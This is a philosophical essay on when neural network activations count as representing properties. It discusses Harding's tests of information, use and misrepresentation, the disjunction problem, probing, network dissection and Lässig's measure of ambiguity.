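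### Harding's three conditions

Harding divides a network at one layer into an upstream part, which computes the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into outputs. The activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

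Harding takes these conditions from existing theories, treats them as building blocks rather than a strict definition, and turns each into a test. The test for information is the standard requirement that a probe reach a low enough cross-entropy on new examples.

The test for use changes activations one at a time. Mutual information is an average over many inputs, so it can't measure the information in a single activation. Harding therefore measures the information in an activation h relative to a probe g, as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction, −H(g(h)). An "ablate" intervention has to raise this entropy for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the downstream part of the network, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the network uses the information.

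Removing information about a concept from a model's representation gives evidence that the model uses the concept only if its output changes in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Without information about grammatical number, it should give each about 50%. If it gives "was" 99% and "were" 1% instead, the intervention has changed the tense, and the result is no evidence that the model uses number.

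The test for misrepresentation uses a "correct" intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards the true label. If this improves the output in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented the property. The table shows how a probe's prediction for "waltzes" might change, and its last column gives the prediction's divergence from the true label, "noun".

| Activation | Verb | Noun | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the truth (bits) |
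|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| After "ablate" | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After "correct" | 10% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The entropy measures the probe's confidence, not whether it is right, so it would be the same if the original prediction were 80% noun. Ablating a wrong activation also brings the prediction closer to the truth, which is one reason to choose inputs that the network gets right when testing whether it uses the information, as Harding recommends. The test for misrepresentation seems too generous in one respect. If the probe starts at 60% noun and a correction to 90% improves the output, the activation counts as misrepresenting the word, although it was merely uncertain.

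Nobody can check every plausible probe or every other property. Harding suggests training several probes and controlling for the properties that feature in rival explanations, so the evidence is a matter of degree. By this standard, amnesic probing only approximates the test for use, because it considers only linear probes, removes as much information as it can when removing some would be enough, and doesn't hold other properties fixed. The weakness of copying in an activation from another sentence is that the researcher has to assume the network represents that sentence correctly.

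### Why information leaves no room for error

Mutual information isn't enough to meet the third condition. Suppose an activation has one value for every noun and another for every verb. The mutual information between the activation and part of speech is the same whichever value we read as "noun", even though one reading gets every word right and the other gets every word wrong.

Exceptions lower the number of bits, but they aren't errors either. If a value occurs with a noun 90% of the time, it indicates a 90% probability of a noun, and that probability is just as accurate when the word is a verb. Dretske's stricter definition also excludes error, because a signal can't carry the information that something is so unless it is so. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that mutual information is also symmetric, so if smoke carries information about fire, fire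 carries information about smoke. Representation isn't symmetric, since a city doesn't represent the map that represents it.

Whether a network's activations count as wrong depends on the evaluator's labels, and the same activations can be wrong under one set of labels and right under another. The labels therefore don't settle what the activations represent. Suppose dogs and foxes at dusk both activate the same internal state. If that state means "dog", the network is wrong about the foxes, but if it means "dog or fox at dusk", the network is never wrong. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding between such meanings the disjunction problem.

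Choosing the label that a state carries the most information about is the wrong way to decide what the state represents, because it makes every mistake part of the meaning. Suppose a state is on only for pictures of dogs and, by mistake, foxes at dusk. If 50% of the pictures show dogs and 10% show foxes at dusk, the state is on for 60% of pictures and its entropy is 0.971 bits. It carries 0.610 bits of information about "dog" and the full 0.971 bits about "dog or fox at dusk". Information about a label can never exceed the entropy of the state, and a label that lists everything that switches the state on always reaches this limit.

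More test data can separate concepts that happen to coincide in a dataset, such as "dog" and "outdoors", but it wouldn't help in the fox example, where we already know the state's response to every possible picture. Both interpretations fit all of these responses and differ only on whether the response to a fox at dusk is a mistake.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor proposed in 1987, and refined in 1990, the idea that errors depend on correct uses but not the other way round. Suppose both dogs and foxes activate an internal state. The state means "dog" if foxes would stop activating it once dogs stopped, but dogs would still activate it if foxes stopped. This test is hard to apply to a network in which both animals activate the state through the same detector for pointed ears. Removing the detector breaks both links, so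 neither seems to depend on the other.

An unwanted cause is also not always an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. No dog is present, but the person hasn't made a mistake. A language model's "dog" state might likewise respond to a question whose answer is "a dog".

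### Who fixes the alternatives?

On one view, the evaluator decides what counts as an error by choosing the question. Harding, for example, stipulates the task, including what counts as a better or worse output. This makes claims testable without first settling whether a language model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. But if a network responds to a fox at dusk as it does to a dog, whether that is an error depends on whether the evaluator asks about "dog" or "dog or fox at dusk". Yetman also objects that a claim tied to one task explains too little. Someone's map of Toronto should help explain how they get from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

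Guerner and colleagues calculated information from a language model's own next-word probabilities, so they didn't have to choose a sample of texts to stand for the language. That helps when studying the model as it is, but the researcher still chooses the concept, and the model's mistakes become part of the standard. If the model is about to write "is" after "the keys", its activation counts as correctly encoding a singular verb, even though English requires a plural. An image classifier doesn't define a distribution over pictures, so it has none of its own to use.

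A third proposal interprets an activation by how the component that reads it responds. As Harding notes, a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, and in a working network the downstream component does the decoding. If a state makes the network write "it barks", this is a reason to interpret the state as "dog" and to count it as an error when a fox at dusk produces it. But the component responds in the same way to both animals, so calling one response a mistake requires a standard for the output, such as accurate descriptions of animals, and the component doesn't supply one. Several components may also read the same activation for different purposes, and researchers have to use probes as stand-ins for them. Which probes are suitable remains an open question.

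Training history can supply a standard for calling a network's response a mistake. Cells in the retina respond when someone presses on their eye. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa observe in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept* that scientists still describe these cells as representing light, because only the response to light is related to their role in vision. Historical theories explain such roles by what selection or learning favoured in the past. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, which Harding uses as an example, a system's task is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. If a network's training data labelled foxes at dusk as foxes, responding to them as dogs raised its error, so we can call that response a mistake without appealing to what today's evaluator wants to know.

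This works less well if the training data contained no foxes at dusk. Every animal that switched the state on during training was then a dog, and so also fit the description "a dog or a fox at dusk". Training is therefore consistent with saying that the state developed because it responded to dogs, or because it responded to dogs and foxes at dusk. Modern language models are harder still to interpret this way because they go through several stages of training with different objectives. Harding notes that they also perform tasks for which nobody explicitly optimised them.

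Historical theories also face the Swampman objection, which Artiga (2012) discusses for the theories of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. The copy behaves like the person, but it has no history, so on these theories its thoughts are about nothing. A network whose weights came from a lucky random draw would be in the same position. Artiga describes Jesse Prinz's response, which appeals to what would cause a concept in nearby possible situations, not what did cause it. Foxes at dusk would cause the "dog" state in nearby situations too, so this response doesn't by itself solve the disjunction problem.

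A trained network's training history seems the best basis for judging what counts as an error, because the objective and often the data are on record. But that history can distinguish only between concepts that training treated differently. Harding accepts that when two properties go together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which of them the network represents. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan concludes more broadly that neither informational theories nor theories based on function pick out content as precise as people assume mental representations to have.

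### Yetman's defence of probing

Yetman argues that language models have representations and that probes can help to find them. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

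The conditions are jointly sufficient, and Yetman leaves open whether they are necessary. They don't include misrepresentation. Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman replies that a driver with an accurate map can reliably get lost by holding it the wrong way round, and a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly can still do well by staying on them.

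These examples count against using improved output as a test for misrepresentation. But both maps can be wrong, so the examples are consistent with Harding's condition, which requires only that misrepresentation is possible.

Yetman also responds to the worry that a probe may have found a correlate of the intended concept rather than the concept itself, as truth probes apparently did. If every probe fails, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that the activations contain neither the concept nor the correlate. If a probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the concept, even if only through the correlate. Similarly, cells in the visual cortex directly indicate patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes that information as information about objects.

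This is a fair defence of the claim that the activations carry information, but a truth probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network processes the correlate as truth. Yetman agrees that a further test is needed. So do Millière and Buckner (2026), who call decoding on its own "merely correlational" in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

The network that learned Othello from lists of moves passes such a test. Li and colleagues retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, and 99.98% of its predicted moves in ordinary games were still legal. This makes it unlikely that the network was just looking up memorised sequences. Nanda and colleagues then changed its activations to represent one player's piece as the other's, and its predictions changed to fit the new board. Late in a game, however, the network often computes its move before it has computed the board, probably because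 almost every empty square is legal by then. So it can represent the board without needing that representation for every move.

### Freiesleben's doubts about single units

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, also requires more than correlation. A part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, but also others that people don't use. For example, noise too faint for people to notice can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben mainly doubts the popular idea that single units represent human concepts.

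Much of the evidence for that idea comes from network dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares the region of a picture that activates a unit with the region that people have labelled as, say, an aeroplane. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Bau and colleagues counted a score of 0.04 or more as a match. Two regions of 100 pixels each reach this score if they share eight pixels. The best examples they showed scored only about 0.3.

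In the network with the most matches, a ResNet, only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit, while up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably have little effect on the network's ability to detect aeroplanes, but this prediction is untested. Removing one unit may have little effect because the other 36 can take its place, so a test would have to remove all 37 together.

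The case against single units is strong, but it doesn't apply to probes that combine all the numbers in an activation. Those probes have trouble with concepts that coincide in the data, as in Freiesleben's example of a dataset where basketballs are the only orange objects.

### Lässig's measure of ambiguity

A file of zeros and ones can be a photograph or a song, depending on the program that opens it. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, argues that conscious states can't be ambiguous in this way and proposes a measure of how ambiguous a representation is:

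ambiguity = H(I|R),

where R is the representation and I is its possible interpretation. If ten interpretations are equally likely given R, the ambiguity is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If only one is possible, it is zero.

To test whether a network's structure can determine what its parts mean, Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only the cosines between their weight vectors. The method averages the cosines from five networks in which the order is known, then tries all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's neurons and picks the one whose cosines best match those averages.

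| Training | Neurons identified correctly | Remaining ambiguity, at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10% | 3.32 |
| Standard | 38% | 2.92 |
| With dropout | 100% | 0 |

The bounds follow from the accuracies by Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given error rate. The two kinds of trained network recognised digits almost equally well, so ambiguity in this sense can differ between networks that perform alike. A separate small transformer decoder did no better than chance when given only two output neurons, because the cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on their order. When given all ten, it did 7.36 times better than chance on networks trained with dropout.

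The figure of zero comes from ten test networks. A method that failed on one network in five would still succeed on ten in a row about 11% of the time. The experiment also measures what the weights reveal about a neuron, not what an activation reveals about a picture.

Lässig considers the objection that the matching method is itself an external decoder, like the program that opens a file, and replies that it discovers structure already in the network. This is convincing for the pattern of similarities, which recurs in networks with different numbers of hidden units. But the names of the digits come from the five reference networks, and the list of ten interpretations comes from Lässig. Lässig acknowledges measuring H(I|R,C), where C is context such as the dataset and the kind of thing being decoded, but argues that structure can reveal context too. The evidence is that a decoder could tell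 digit networks from clothing networks with 99.8% accuracy when they had been trained with dropout, though it had only two datasets to choose from.

The measure doesn't solve the disjunction problem either. Suppose all these networks misclassify certain badly written 1s as 7s. The method would still match the right neuron to "7", but the match wouldn't show whether the neuron means "7" or "7 or badly written 1", because the reference networks respond in the same way.

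### Is encoding subjective?

Even if the amount of information depends on alternatives that a person chooses, encoding need not be a matter of opinion. As Dretske's account already suggests, a relation can be objective even when someone has to choose what to relate. A town can be 50 miles from one city and 100 miles from another, and neither distance is a matter of opinion. Likewise, whether an activation separates dogs from cars, or dogs from cats, doesn't depend on who runs the test.

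Yetman makes a similar point about explanation. BERT sometimes classifies one sentence as following from another just because their words overlap. This rule works on many datasets, so it can help explain BERT's good results there. A researcher who wants to know whether BERT understands language will care more about the datasets on which it fails. A researcher who wants to explain the good results is asking a different question, and the two can agree on the answers to both.

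The reply is right about information, and about use once we specify the intervention and the output. It is less complete on misrepresentation. We can say objectively that a response is wrong by the labels used in training, but that doesn't establish that those labels are the right standard for the network.
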